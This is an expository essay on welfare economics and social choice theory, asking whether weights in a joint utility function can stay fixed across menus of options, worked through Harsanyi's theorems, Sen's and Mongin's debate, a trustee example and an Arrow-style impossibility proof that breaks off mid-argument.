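# Can the weights in a joint utility function be fixed independently of the feasible options?

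## Utilities, weights and feasible options

A joint utility function is a rule for deciding on behalf of several people. The decision-maker puts a number on how good each option is for each person, multiplies each person's number by a weight, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total. The weights determine how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. A decision-maker might choose them once and keep them whatever options are available, or might have to reset them when the options change. Economists and philosophers disagree about which is right, partly because "fixed weights" can mean several things.

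Trustees face this problem in practice. Suppose a trust pays Ann an income for life and then passes whatever is left to Ben. The trustee must decide whether to hold bonds or shares, whether to repair the house, and how much to pay out each year, and most of these decisions help one beneficiary a little at the other's expense. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 803*, a trustee with two or more beneficiaries must act impartially, with due regard to their respective interests. The Illinois General Assembly's *(760 ILCS 3/803)* adds that the trustee must treat them equitably in light of the trust's purposes, including any intention to favour one of them, so a founder who wants Ann to come first can say so before any decision arises. Neither statute sets a rate of exchange between Ann's income and Ben's inheritance, or requires the rate to stay the same across decisions.

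### Where the numbers come from

The numbers in a joint utility function come from preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her ranking alone does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by varying the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok must get 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

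A utility function here assigns a number to each prize so that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers the one with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, with each counted in proportion to its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person has such a function if her preferences meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two lotteries. Second, her preferences never run in a circle. Third, if she prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the first and third is as good to her as the second. Fourth, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them she prefers.

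The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is again three quarters of the way up the scale. This new function, u′ = 4u + 1, fits the traveller's choices just as well. In general, if u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

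How differences on one person's utility scale compare is therefore a fact about that person. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the behavioural test in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. In the holiday case, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is larger than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff if and only if the traveller prefers Bangkok for certain to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. She does, since Bangkok's utility of 3/4 is more than the coin toss's expected utility of 1/2.

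No such test connects her unit with anyone else's. Two travellers might agree on every lottery over the three cities even if, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa remarked in 1957 that "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" against which to measure both people's units. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, start from that remark and ask when something could serve as such a measure. In their simplest example, every extra unit of a certain good adds a constant amount to each person's utility, however much of anything that person already has, so the good can serve as a common yardstick. But the same group may have several possible yardsticks, which will generally produce sums that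 rank the options differently. Choosing between them then requires a further economic or moral reason.

People still compare gains across persons. In Harsanyi's everyday example, someone with a spare concert ticket gives it to the friend they think would enjoy the concert most. A judgement that one party's gain is larger or smaller than another's is called an interpersonal comparison. Harsanyi thought that people often get these comparisons wrong, especially across cultures, but that the comparisons are still meaningful. They add information that the parties' preferences over lotteries do not contain.

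### Ann, Ben and three options

Let Ann and Ben each have a utility function with a stated unit, and let there be three options. Option x gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, option y gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and option c, a compromise, gives each of them 6. Written as pairs with Ann first, x = (10, 0), y = (0, 10) and c = (6, 6). The joint utility of an option is

W = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Ben's weight × Ben's utility).

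Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under fairly mild conditions a rational joint ranking has to take this form, although, as Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out, he did not identify the weights. The choice among the three options depends on them entirely:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Total at weights 1:1 | Total at weights 1:2 | Total at weights 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
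| x | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **20** |
| y | 0 | 10 | 10 | **20** | 10 |
| c | 6 | 6 | **12** | 18 | 18 |

With equal weights, c ranks highest. Doubling Ben's weight puts y first, and doubling Ann's puts x first. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so 5:5 gives the same ranking as 1:1.

Multiplying Ben's utility function by 10 does not change his preferences, because its unit was arbitrary, but the utilities become (0, 100) for y and (6, 60) for c. If his weight is also divided by 10, so that the weights are 1 and 0.1, the totals are the same as before: 10 for x, 10 for y and 12 for c. If the weights stay at 1:1, the totals are 10, 100 and 66, and y wins. Equal weights therefore select the compromise, c, on Ben's original scale but his favourite, y, on the new one, so a weight is meaningless unless the unit of utility is stated.

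Critics of utilitarian readings of Harsanyi's result object that equal weights are meaningless when each person's utility function is not unique. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) report this objection in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* and reply that it does not apply to their framework, because they assume from the outset that gains and losses are comparable between people. Under that assumption, one can still change the units of utility, but only by the same factor for everyone. The reply is sound within limits, since it assumes interpersonal comparability without deriving it.

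By contrast, the choice of zero point doesn't affect how the options rank, because adding a constant, such as 1,000, to all of Ben's utilities raises every option's total by the same amount.

We can also describe what a weight means without mentioning units. With the original numbers, weights of 1:1 express the judgement that Ann's gain from having x instead of y matters as much as Ben's gain from having y instead of x. That judgement stays the same under any rescaling, provided we adjust the weights to compensate. So asking whether the weights can stay fixed means asking whether judgements like this one can.

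### The frontier and the slope of a line

If we plot Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, option x lies on the horizontal axis at 10, y lies on the vertical axis at 10, and c lies beyond the straight line joining them. If the decision-maker can also use lotteries, the points between these options become available. For example, a coin toss between y and c gives Ann an expected utility of 3 and Ben one of 8. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible outcomes at which neither can gain without the other losing. Here it runs from y to c with a slope of −2/3, then bends and falls more steeply to x with a slope of −3/2.

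All the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, whose slope is minus Ann's weight divided by Ben's. The choice is the last point of the feasible set that this line touches as it moves outwards. At weights of 1:1 the slope is −1, which lies between the slopes of the two stretches of frontier, so the line touches the corner c. At 1:2 the slope is −1/2, flatter than either stretch, and the line touches y. At 2:1 it is −2 and the line touches x. At 2:3 the line lies along the whole stretch from y to c, and both options total 30. Option c is chosen whenever Ben's weight is between two thirds and one and a half times Ann's, so a decision-maker who picks c reveals only that the weights are in this range.

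*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard results connecting weights to the frontier. It assumes that the set of attainable utilities includes its own boundary and is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then each outcome on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of utilities in which no weight is negative, and maximising a sum with strictly positive weights always leads to an outcome on the frontier. The second result requires strictly positive weights because, with a weight of zero on Ben, the decision-maker would be indifferent between (10, 0) and (10, 3), although (10, 3) is better for Ben and no worse for Ann.

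Convexity matters more. Suppose the compromise gave only 4 to each, and lotteries were not available. It would still be on the frontier, since moving to x hurts Ben and moving to y hurts Ann. But no weights would select it, because the favourite option of the person with the larger weight would have a higher weighted total. If lotteries were allowed, a coin toss between x and y would give each person an expected 5, which is better for both than the compromise. Che and colleagues note that allowing all lotteries over outcomes makes the set of choices convex.

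So for a single decision, some weights will nearly always fit a sensible choice, and saying that the decision-maker has weights tells us almost nothing. A second decision can test the claim. Suppose the trustee picks c from the three options, and later chooses between c and a new option worth 2 to Ann and 16 to Ben. If she keeps to c because she likes an even split, Ben's weight can be at most 0.4 times Ann's. But her first choice required Ben's weight to be at least two thirds of Ann's, so no single pair of weights fits both decisions, even though each decision fits some pair.

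### Three things "fixed" can mean

Peitler and Schlag distinguish the menu, which is the set of options feasible in the current decision, from the setting, which is the larger set of all options regarded as possible, whether or not they are feasible now. In the example, the trustee's first menu was x, y and c, and the option worth 2 and 16 was in the setting from the start. A profile lists all parties' preferences over the setting.

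One meaning of "fixed", then, is that the weights are the same for every menu. If preferences stay the same, adding or removing options does not change the trade-off between Ann and Ben. The weights of the trustee who likes an even split are not fixed in this sense. At the permissive end, *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) describes a planner who needs only some set of weights for each decision problem, and the weights for different problems can be unrelated. These weights multiply the probabilities with which people choose each option, rather than their utilities. Within each menu, such a planner satisfies a version of the Pareto principle, the rule that a joint choice should respect whatever all the parties agree on.

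Fixed weights can also mean weights that are the same for every profile. Suppose Ben changes his mind and comes to like c almost as much as y. His old utility function no longer represents him, and the unit of his new one is arbitrary. The instruction "keep Ben's weight at 1" is therefore incomplete for the same reason that "give Ann and Ben equal weight" was, because it doesn't specify how large the new unit is relative to the old. Fixing the weights across menus does not raise this problem, since the utility functions and their units stay the same from one menu to the next.

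Weights can also change over time. A trustee could use one pair of weights on every menu this year and a different pair on every menu next year, perhaps because Ben has hired a better lawyer, or because Ann lost out last time and the trustee wants to make it up to her. The rule can stay the same while the weights change. "Always choose the most even split available" is a fixed rule, but the weights that would fit its choices differ from menu to menu. People who argue for fixed weights and people who argue for a fixed rule can easily misunderstand each other.

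Changing the weights over time can leave both parties worse off. Suppose the trustee takes 3 units from Ben in March to give Ann 2, then takes 3 from Ann in April to give Ben 2. Each transfer makes sense under some weights, but if utilities add across months, Ann and Ben each end up one unit worse off than if the trustee had done nothing. Keeping the weights constant can instead put the same party at a disadvantage every month. If the trustee keeps the weights at 1:1 and faces the same monthly choice between (6, 6) and (2, 16), the trustee will always choose (2, 16), and Ann will get 2 each month when she could have had 6.

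One answer ties the weights to the menu of feasible options. Peitler and Schlag recommend this for an arbitrator, arguing that a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve and should not be affected by options they would never agree to. Their method rescales each party's utility to a common range over the menu. The established bargaining rules also tie the weights to the menu, but in other ways. The other answer fixes the weights before any particular menu appears, based either on the setting as a whole or on a judgement made in advance, such as the instruction an Illinois founder may leave for the trustee. For policymakers, Peitler and Schlag favour weights based on the setting, because policymakers often face a series of yes-or-no decisions that need to be consistent over time. They conclude that no single rule suits every situation, and warn that a planner who is free to tailor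 the context to each application could justify almost any choice.

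## Harsanyi's theorem and the source of its weights

Most arguments for a weighted sum rest on what economists now call the aggregation theorem, which Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Its weights come from a ranking that the decision-maker must already have.

The theorem has three premises. Ann and Ben each satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions on preferences between lotteries, so each has a utility function. The group's ranking, which here is the trustee's, satisfies the same four conditions, so it has a utility function too, which we can call W. Finally, whenever Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries, the trustee is also indifferent. This last premise is called Pareto indifference. Together the premises imply that, for every option and every lottery,

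W = (a × Ann's utility) + (b × Ben's utility) + a constant.

The numbers a and b are the weights, and the constant does not affect the ranking. None of the premises involves adding anything up.

### Where the addition comes from

To see why the ranking must be a sum, take the options x = (10, 0), y = (0, 10) and c = (6, 6), and add an option n = (0, 0) in which neither person gets anything. Since the zero point of W is arbitrary, let W(n) = 0. Now compare two lotteries, each settled by tossing a coin. In the first, heads gives c and tails gives n. In the second, heads gives a 60% chance of x and otherwise n, which is worth an expected 6 to Ann and 0 to Ben, while tails gives a 60% chance of y and otherwise n, which is worth 0 to Ann and 6 to Ben. The expected pay-offs are:

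| | First lottery, heads | First lottery, tails | Second lottery, heads | Second lottery, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ann gets 6 on one side of the coin and 0 on the other in both lotteries, and so does Ben. Each of them expects 3 either way and is indifferent, so the trustee must be indifferent as well. Her expected utility from the first lottery is half of W(c). The second amounts to a 30% chance of x, a 30% chance of y and a 40% chance of n, so her expected utility from it is 0.3W(x) + 0.3W(y). Setting the two equal and doubling gives

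W(c) = 0.6W(x) + 0.6W(y).

If we write a for W(x)/10 and b for W(y)/10, this becomes W(c) = 6a + 6b, which is the weighted sum. The same steps work for any other option. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a proof of this kind about dividing fruit and trace the addition to the laws of probability. An expected utility is a sum over the ways the coin can land, and Pareto indifference lets us replace it with a sum over people.

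The proof also shows that Ann's weight is the value the trustee places on x compared with n, divided by Ann's gain of 10 units. Suppose the trustee is indifferent between x for certain and an even chance of y or n. Then W(x) is half of W(y), and the weights are 1:2. The weights describe a trade-off the trustee has already made, and she cannot derive it from the theorem.

### What a fair-minded trustee has to give up

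In the first lottery in the table, Ann and Ben win or lose together, while in the second, at most one of them gets anything. A trustee who dislikes inequality might prefer the first, but Pareto indifference rules out that preference.

Suppose she tries to judge every option by how the worse-off person does. A coin toss between x and y always leaves someone with 0, so if she looks at outcomes after the coin lands, she prefers giving each person 4. But Ann and Ben would both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 5, so she has overruled a unanimous preference. If she instead looks at expected utilities before the coin lands, the worse-off person gets 0 under x, 0 under y and 5 under the toss, so she ranks the toss above both x and y. That violates the expected-utility conditions, under which a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either.

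The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair group ranking should prefer the toss and that the expected-utility conditions are therefore wrong for groups. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato find the same split between those who judge prospects before the uncertainty is resolved and those who judge results afterwards throughout the later literature on equality. Someone who rejects constant weights because they allow very uneven outcomes therefore has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises, and should say which one.

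The premises also require Ann, Ben and the trustee to use the same probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that, for one broad class of preferences, a planner can give everyone a positive weight only if their predictions partly agree.

### When the weights are positive and unique

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. A spiteful trustee who ranks options by Ann's utility minus Ben's satisfies it, because she is indifferent whenever both of them are. Strong Pareto excludes her. It requires the group to rank one option above another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The group must therefore rank (10, 3) above (10, 0), so Ben's weight must be positive, and by the same reasoning so must Ann's. A weaker principle, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option, does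 not guarantee positive weights. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) uses a variant of the theorem in which the weights are nonnegative and not all zero, which still allows a trustee to ignore Ben entirely.

The choice of which utilities to add also matters. If Ann cares about Ben, her preferences already reflect that concern. A planner might want to leave it out so that well-loved people do not count twice. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) analyses a rule that adds up only the self-regarding parts of people's utilities. In one example with three people, this sum is not a nonnegative combination of their full utilities. By Harsanyi's theorem, the rule must then sometimes rank an option lower even though nobody considers it worse.

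Positive weights need not be unique. If Ann and Ben had identical utility functions, weights of 1:1 and 1:3 would produce the same ranking, because every option would give both of them the same utility. The weights are unique, apart from a common factor, under a condition called independent prospects, which requires that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Our three options meet this condition. For Ann, the two prospects can be c and a lottery that gives y with probability 0.6 and x with probability 0.4. Ben gets 6 from either, while Ann gets 6 from c and only 4 from the lottery. The trustee's preference between them therefore depends only on Ann's utility, which lets us separate her weight from Ben's.

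D'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that Harsanyi's proof relied on this condition without stating it. Later proofs do not need the condition, but without it the weights may not be unique. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the condition harmless in ethics, where we can imagine any combination of fates for Ann and Ben. It is less harmless when inferring a real trustee's weights from her decisions, because the two beneficiaries' interests may rise and fall together in every case she faces.

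### Why the menu makes no difference

In Harsanyi's theorem, the trustee has a single ranking of all lotteries over all the options, and a menu only determines which part of that ranking she consults. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the weights are the same for every menu.

Suppose instead that the trustee has a separate ranking for each menu. When x, y and c are all available, she uses weights of 1:1, so x and y tie and c comes first. When c is unavailable, she uses weights of 1:2 and prefers y to x. Each ranking satisfies the expected-utility conditions and strong Pareto on its own menu. Harsanyi's proof therefore gives a pair of weights for each ranking, but it doesn't connect the two pairs. To connect them we need menu independence, the condition that removing options leaves the ranking of the remaining options unchanged. Peitler and Schlag list this as a separate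 axiom, and point out that Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of social choice, assumed it without saying so.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that within any one menu, a trustee who accepts its premises must trade Ann's utility for Ben's at a constant rate, however well or badly off each of them is. Extending that rate to other menus takes a separate argument, so the theorem cannot settle a dispute between someone who wants constant weights and someone who wants to adapt them to what is feasible.

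### Sen's objection and Mongin's reply

Weights can also vary with people's preferences. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, classifies the theorem as a single-profile result, meaning it deals with one list of individual preferences and one group ranking. If Ben comes to like c almost as much as y, we have to apply the theorem again to the new list, and it gives a new pair of weights. Ben's weight might, for example, go from being equal to Ann's to being a third of hers.

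Amartya Sen objected in 1986 that a sum of this kind is not yet utilitarian. He asked for weights "determined independently of the utility functions to be aggregated", and preferably all equal to 1, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994). Harsanyi suggested choosing the units so that the weights are equal, which is always possible because the units are arbitrary. Mongin and Pivato reply that no premise of the theorem justifies this step, and they regret that Harsanyi moved away from his earlier view that each observer has her own weighting.

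Mongin answered Sen by letting Ann's and Ben's utility functions vary. In his version, a rule takes any profile, meaning any pair of utility functions they might have, and returns a group ranking that satisfies the expected-utility conditions and Pareto indifference. If two profiles assign the same utilities to x and y, the rule must also rank x and y the same way in both. Provided there are lotteries over at least three distinct prizes, the same weights then work for every profile, and they are unique up to a common factor.

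The proof first shows that the rule ranks options only by the pair of utility numbers they give Ann and Ben. If one option gives (6, 6) under one profile and a different option gives (6, 6) under another, the rule has to treat them alike. The ranking of pairs also satisfies the expected-utility conditions, so it must order them by a weighted sum. Strong Pareto makes the weights positive. If we also require that swapping Ann's and Ben's utility functions leaves the group ranking unchanged, the weights must be equal.

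This meets Sen's demand, but only because the rule's input is utility functions, including their units. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 leaves his choices unchanged but gives the rule a different input, which can change the ranking. With equal weights, c ranks first before the change and y ranks first after it. Mongin proves that, given his other conditions, applying the independence condition on lotteries to the group is equivalent to treating differences in utility as comparable between people. If the ranking had to ignore separate changes in Ann's and Ben's units, only dictatorial rules would remain. D'Aspremont and Mongin reach a similar theorem by keeping everyone's preferences fixed and varying only the utility functions that represent them. Keeping the weights constant therefore depends on information that preferences do not contain.

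Philosophers disagree about where that information enters Harsanyi's original theorem. John Broome thinks it enters through the assumption that the group can rank every pair of options, since a trustee who ranks x against y has already compared Ann's gain with Ben's. Mongin thinks no single premise is responsible. Harsanyi denied that the theorem depends on interpersonal comparisons, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, arguing that the weights convert each person's utilities into values on the group's own scale before those values are added. The dispute makes little practical difference to a trustee, because if she has no view about whose gain matters more, she does not have the ranking that the theorem starts from.

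### Utility and wellbeing

Sen and Weymark also questioned whether the numbers in the sum measure how well people's lives go. The utility functions used here are convenient because their expected values match people's choices between lotteries, but other numbers can represent the same preferences. If we square each of Ann's utilities, including the utility of each lottery as a whole, the new numbers put everything in the same order and lose only the link with expected values. We therefore need a reason to think that the original numbers measure wellbeing and the squares don't.

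The answer affects the choice. Suppose that each person's wellbeing is the square of their utility. Then x gives Ann a wellbeing of 100 and Ben 0, while c gives each of them 36, or 72 in total. With equal weights, c has the highest total utility, but x and y tie for the highest total wellbeing. A constant weight on utility would also mean that the weight on wellbeing falls as wellbeing rises. Raising Ann's wellbeing from 0 to 1 would add 1 to her utility, but raising it from 99 to 100 would add only about 0.05. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this is a version of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when the person who receives it is worse off.

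Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to add up people's utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and described this as a "camouflage operation". The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She compares wellbeing with the size of boxes. We can tell which of two cubes is bigger by seeing which doorways they fit through, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage does not decide between these. Greaves tentatively concludes that "wellbeing" was in the same position before the 1940s. People agreed, at least roughly, on what made a life better or worse, but nothing settled how to measure the size of the difference. On this view, Harsanyi was free to adopt the scale that lotteries provide, because there was no earlier scale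 he could have confused it with.

But other scales are possible, such as a count of the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, or a physical quantity that corresponds to happiness, if neuroscience finds one. Mongin adds that experiments have generally not supported the idea that utilities derived from lotteries match people's direct judgements of how much they prefer one thing to another. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position, arguing that Sen showed only that utility might not measure wellbeing.

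Even if Greaves is right, her argument concerns the scale for each person taken separately. She accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted sum and leave the weights open, but sets that problem aside.

### Comparing lives from the outside

The main argument for fixed weights is that they represent facts about wellbeing. If Ann gains half as much from having x instead of y as Ben gains from having y instead of x, this remains true when c is withdrawn or a new option is added. A trustee who changed her weights with the menu would therefore be wrong about the facts on at least one menu.

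Harsanyi's second theorem, the impartial observer theorem, gives a way to think about such comparisons. It concerns an observer who has an equal chance of becoming Ann or Ben, and who would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. She ranks positions such as "being Ann when the trustee chooses x" and "being Ben when the trustee chooses y", along with lotteries over them. Her ranking satisfies the expected-utility conditions. She also accepts each person's own preferences, so if Ann prefers x to c, the observer would rather be Ann with x than Ann with c. Harsanyi then takes the group's ranking of options to be the observer's ranking when she is equally likely to be either person.

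Since the observer shares Ann's preferences when she imagines being Ann, her utilities for Ann's positions must be Ann's own utilities multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The same is true for Ben. Averaging over the two equally likely identities gives a weighted sum in which those multipliers are the weights. For example, suppose she considers being Ann with y and being Ben with x, the worst position for each of them, to be equally bad. Suppose also that she is indifferent between being Ann with x for certain and being Ben with an even chance of x or y. Then Ann's 10 units count for half as much on the observer's scale as Ben's 10 units. The weights are therefore 1:2, and the observer reached them without asking which options were feasible. With these weights, the trustee should choose y from x, y and c.

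In principle, the same approach can deal with changes in preferences. Harsanyi supposes that people's utilities depend on their resources and on personal characteristics shaped by genes, education and experience, and that the psychological laws connecting these are the same for everyone. He calls the resulting function the extended utility function. If Ben changes his mind about c, his characteristics have changed under the same laws, so his new utilities are in the same units as his old ones. The instruction "keep Ben's weight the same" would then have a definite meaning, which it otherwise lacks.

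### The evidence for such comparisons

Harsanyi admits that we know very little about these psychological laws, so any real observer has to rely on her own rough estimate of them. He still thinks that the economist Lionel Robbins and others influenced by logical positivism exaggerated the difficulty for ordinary goods and misfortunes. But he allows that some cases may be hopeless. If a group of people claim to get great enjoyment from a very obscure kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way of telling whether they do or are deceiving themselves. He expects few moral or political decisions to depend on such cases. A trust's decision might depend on one, though, if Ben wants the family's paintings and Ann wants the money from selling them.

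Mongin and Pivato raise a deeper problem about imagining oneself as someone else. A person today can imagine having some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's characteristics, but presumably not all of them, and not the same ones in both cases. An observer who sets aside all her own preferences may also give up whatever made her the person judging. The less fully she can imagine being Ann and Ben, the less we learn about them from her comparison.

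A more direct measurement would help. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons between people using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If Ann could perceive 20 such steps between y and x, and Ben 40, we could count Ben's gain as twice as large and set the weights at 1:2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk object that this treats every perceptible step as the same amount of wellbeing for everyone. A more sensitive person would then gain more from the same rise in income just because they notice finer differences. Judging the steps equal in value is itself an interpersonal comparison, so counting them cannot justify it.

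### Disagreement between observers

Two well-informed observers can still arrive at different group rankings from the same information about Ann and Ben, because each observer's ranking of lotteries over positions reflects her own attitude to risk. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik noted in 1968 that this attitude is subjective.

The equal chance of being either person is another source of disagreement. Harsanyi based it on the principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely, which many philosophers reject. Edi Karni and Mongin independently developed versions in which the observer uses her own probabilities, which can change the weights. If our observer thinks she has a two-thirds chance of being Ann, Ann's weight doubles relative to Ben's, so the ratio changes from 1:2 to 1:1 and the choice moves from y to c. Mongin and Pivato conclude that, without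 an argument for one set of probabilities, there are as many group rankings as there are sets. They think that insisting on equal chances because Ann and Ben deserve equal treatment would defeat the purpose of the thought experiment, which was to derive as much as possible from ignorance and as little as possible from ethical assumptions.

This disagreement undermines the claim that there is one correct pair of weights, but it is not a reason to vary the weights with the menu. An observer who favours 1:1 and another who favours 1:2 will choose differently from x, y and c, but neither has any reason to change her weights when c is unavailable. Someone has to decide which observer to follow, and if the trustee decides afresh for every menu, the weights will vary. The founder of a trust can prevent this by specifying in the trust's terms which observer to follow.

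### Reading comparisons off the group's ranking

A trustee who cannot decide between several pairs of weights might keep them all and judge each option by the pair least favourable to it. Suppose Ann's weight can be anything from one third to two thirds, with Ben's making up the rest. Then x and y are each worth 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3, and c is worth 6. A coin toss between x and y gives each person an expected utility of 5, so it is worth 5 whatever the weights. It ranks above both x and y, as Diamond thought it should, so the trustee's ranking violates the expected-utility conditions.

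Economists call such a rule min-of-means. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that it often removes the ambiguity between weights and units. With a single pair of weights, we can multiply Ben's utilities by 10 and divide his weight by 10 without changing the ranking. With a range of weights, we can learn more from the trustee's choices. When Ann has less utility than Ben, the least favourable weights are 2:1, so the trustee would give up 2 units of Ben's utility for 1 of Ann's. When Ann has more, the rate is reversed. The rate therefore changes where the trustee treats their utility levels as equal. If we multiplied Ben's utilities by 10, the change would come at pairs such as (6, 60), and no min-of-means rule whose weights sum to 1 could produce it.

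Mononen proves that the utilities are unique up to a common change of unit and zero point, and that the smallest set of weights that fits the ranking is unique, exactly when every transfer of utility from one person to another changes the group's welfare in some situation. He assumes that Ann and Ben still satisfy the expected-utility conditions, that the trustee satisfies them where there is no trade-off between the two, and that the available lotteries allow each person's utility to vary separately. One family of rules he considers mixes the average utility with the utility of the worst-off person. Every rule in this family meets this condition except the utilitarian one, which uses only the average. Whether the method extends to other kinds of rule is still open.

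The result depends on the convention that every pair of weights has the same total. If the totals could differ, we could again multiply Ben's utilities by 10, divide his weight by 10 in each pair, and keep the ranking unchanged. Even with this convention, we learn only which levels of Ann's and Ben's utility the trustee treats as equal, and we cannot tell from her ranking whether she is right.

The trustee's ranking is also the same for every menu, even though no single pair of weights describes it. She applies weights of 2:1 to options that leave Ann behind and 1:2 to options that leave Ben behind. So a trustee can satisfy menu independence without constant weights if she gives up the expected-utility conditions for the group.

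## Why preferences alone cannot supply fixed weights

A trustee who has already decided how Ann's gains compare with Ben's can apply the same weights to every set of options. But suppose she has no view on this and would rather not form one. She wants a rule that derives the group's ranking from Ann's and Ben's preferences alone, treats the two equally, and keeps the same trade-off when options are added or removed. Peitler and Schlag prove that no such rule exists. Their result is a variant of the impossibility theorem Arrow published in the early 1950s. They call their result unsurprising because several of their conditions are stronger than his.

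### The five conditions

Let S be the menu and R the profile. An aggregation rule takes S and R and returns ≽(S,R), the trustee's ranking of all lotteries over S. The expression p ≽(S,R) q means she considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q, and ≻ means "strictly better". The symbols ≽ᵢ and ≻ᵢ stand for person i's preferences. Two rankings agree on S if they put all lotteries over S in the same order. The rule must return a ranking for every profile of expected-utility preferences, since the trustee can't know beforehand what Ann and Ben will want.

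| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | The trustee's ranking meets the expected-utility conditions | ≽(S,R) satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for every S and R |
| Strong Pareto | She follows Ann and Ben wherever they do not conflict | If p ≽ᵢ q for every i, then p ≽(S,R) q. If also p ≻ᵢ q for some i, then p ≻(S,R) q |
| Anonymity | Exchanging Ann's and Ben's preferences changes nothing | If R′ is a permutation of R, then ≽(S,R′) = ≽(S,R) |
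| Arrow independence | Preferences about options outside the menu make no difference | If R and R′ agree on S, then ≽(S,R′) = ≽(S,R) |
| Menu independence | Removing options leaves the ranking of the rest unchanged | If S′ ⊆ S, then ≽(S,R) and ≽(S′,R) agree on S′ |

Arrow independence and menu independence are easy to confuse, but a rule can satisfy either without the other. Suppose the trustee is comparing x with c. Under Arrow independence, Ben's opinion of y cannot affect the comparison if y is unavailable. Under menu independence, the comparison cannot depend on whether y is available.

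### A proof with three options

Suppose Ann prefers b to a and a to c, while Ben prefers a to c and c to b. On the menu {a, b}, Ann wants b and Ben wants a. With only two prizes, each person simply prefers the lottery that gives their favourite a higher chance, so we cannot tell from their preferences who cares more. A trustee who treats everyone equally must therefore rank a and b level. The same reasoning applies to the menu {b, c}, where Ann wants b and Ben wants c, so b and c are level too. By menu independence, both ties still hold when all three options are available, so a must tie with c. But Ann and Ben both prefer a to c, so strong Pareto requires the trustee to rank a above c.

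The ties depend on anonymity and on neutrality, the requirement that the names of the options make no difference. Suppose the trustee ranked a above b. Anonymity would require her to do the same after Ann and Ben exchanged preferences. If we then exchanged the two options, neutrality would require her to rank b above a. After both exchanges, Ann wants b and Ben wants a, just as at the start. Their opinions of c may have changed, but Arrow independence makes those irrelevant. The trustee would therefore have to rank a above b and b above a, which is a contradiction.

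Neutrality is not one of the five conditions, and a trustee might have reasons to reject it. She could break ties in favour of the status quo, or of an option that the trust's founder mentioned by name. The five conditions rule this out, however, as we can show by adapting a step from Peitler and Schlag's proofs that uses copies of the options:

1. Suppose the trustee ranks a at least as high as b when Ann wants b and Ben wants a. By anonymity, she does the same when Ann wants a and Ben wants b.
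2. Take two options outside the menu, p and q. By Arrow independence, we can suppose that both people find p exactly as good as a, and q exactly as good as b, without affecting the ranking. Add p and q to the menu. Strong Pareto makes p tie with a, and q with b, so p ranks at least as high as q.
3. Remove a and b, which leaves p and q in the same order. Since a and b are now outside the menu, we can change what people think of them. Let both people find b exactly as good as p, and a exactly as good as q.
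4. Put a and b back. Now b ranks at least as high as a, while Ann wants b and Ben wants a, as they did originally. By Arrow independence, the same ranking must hold in the original case, so a and b tie.

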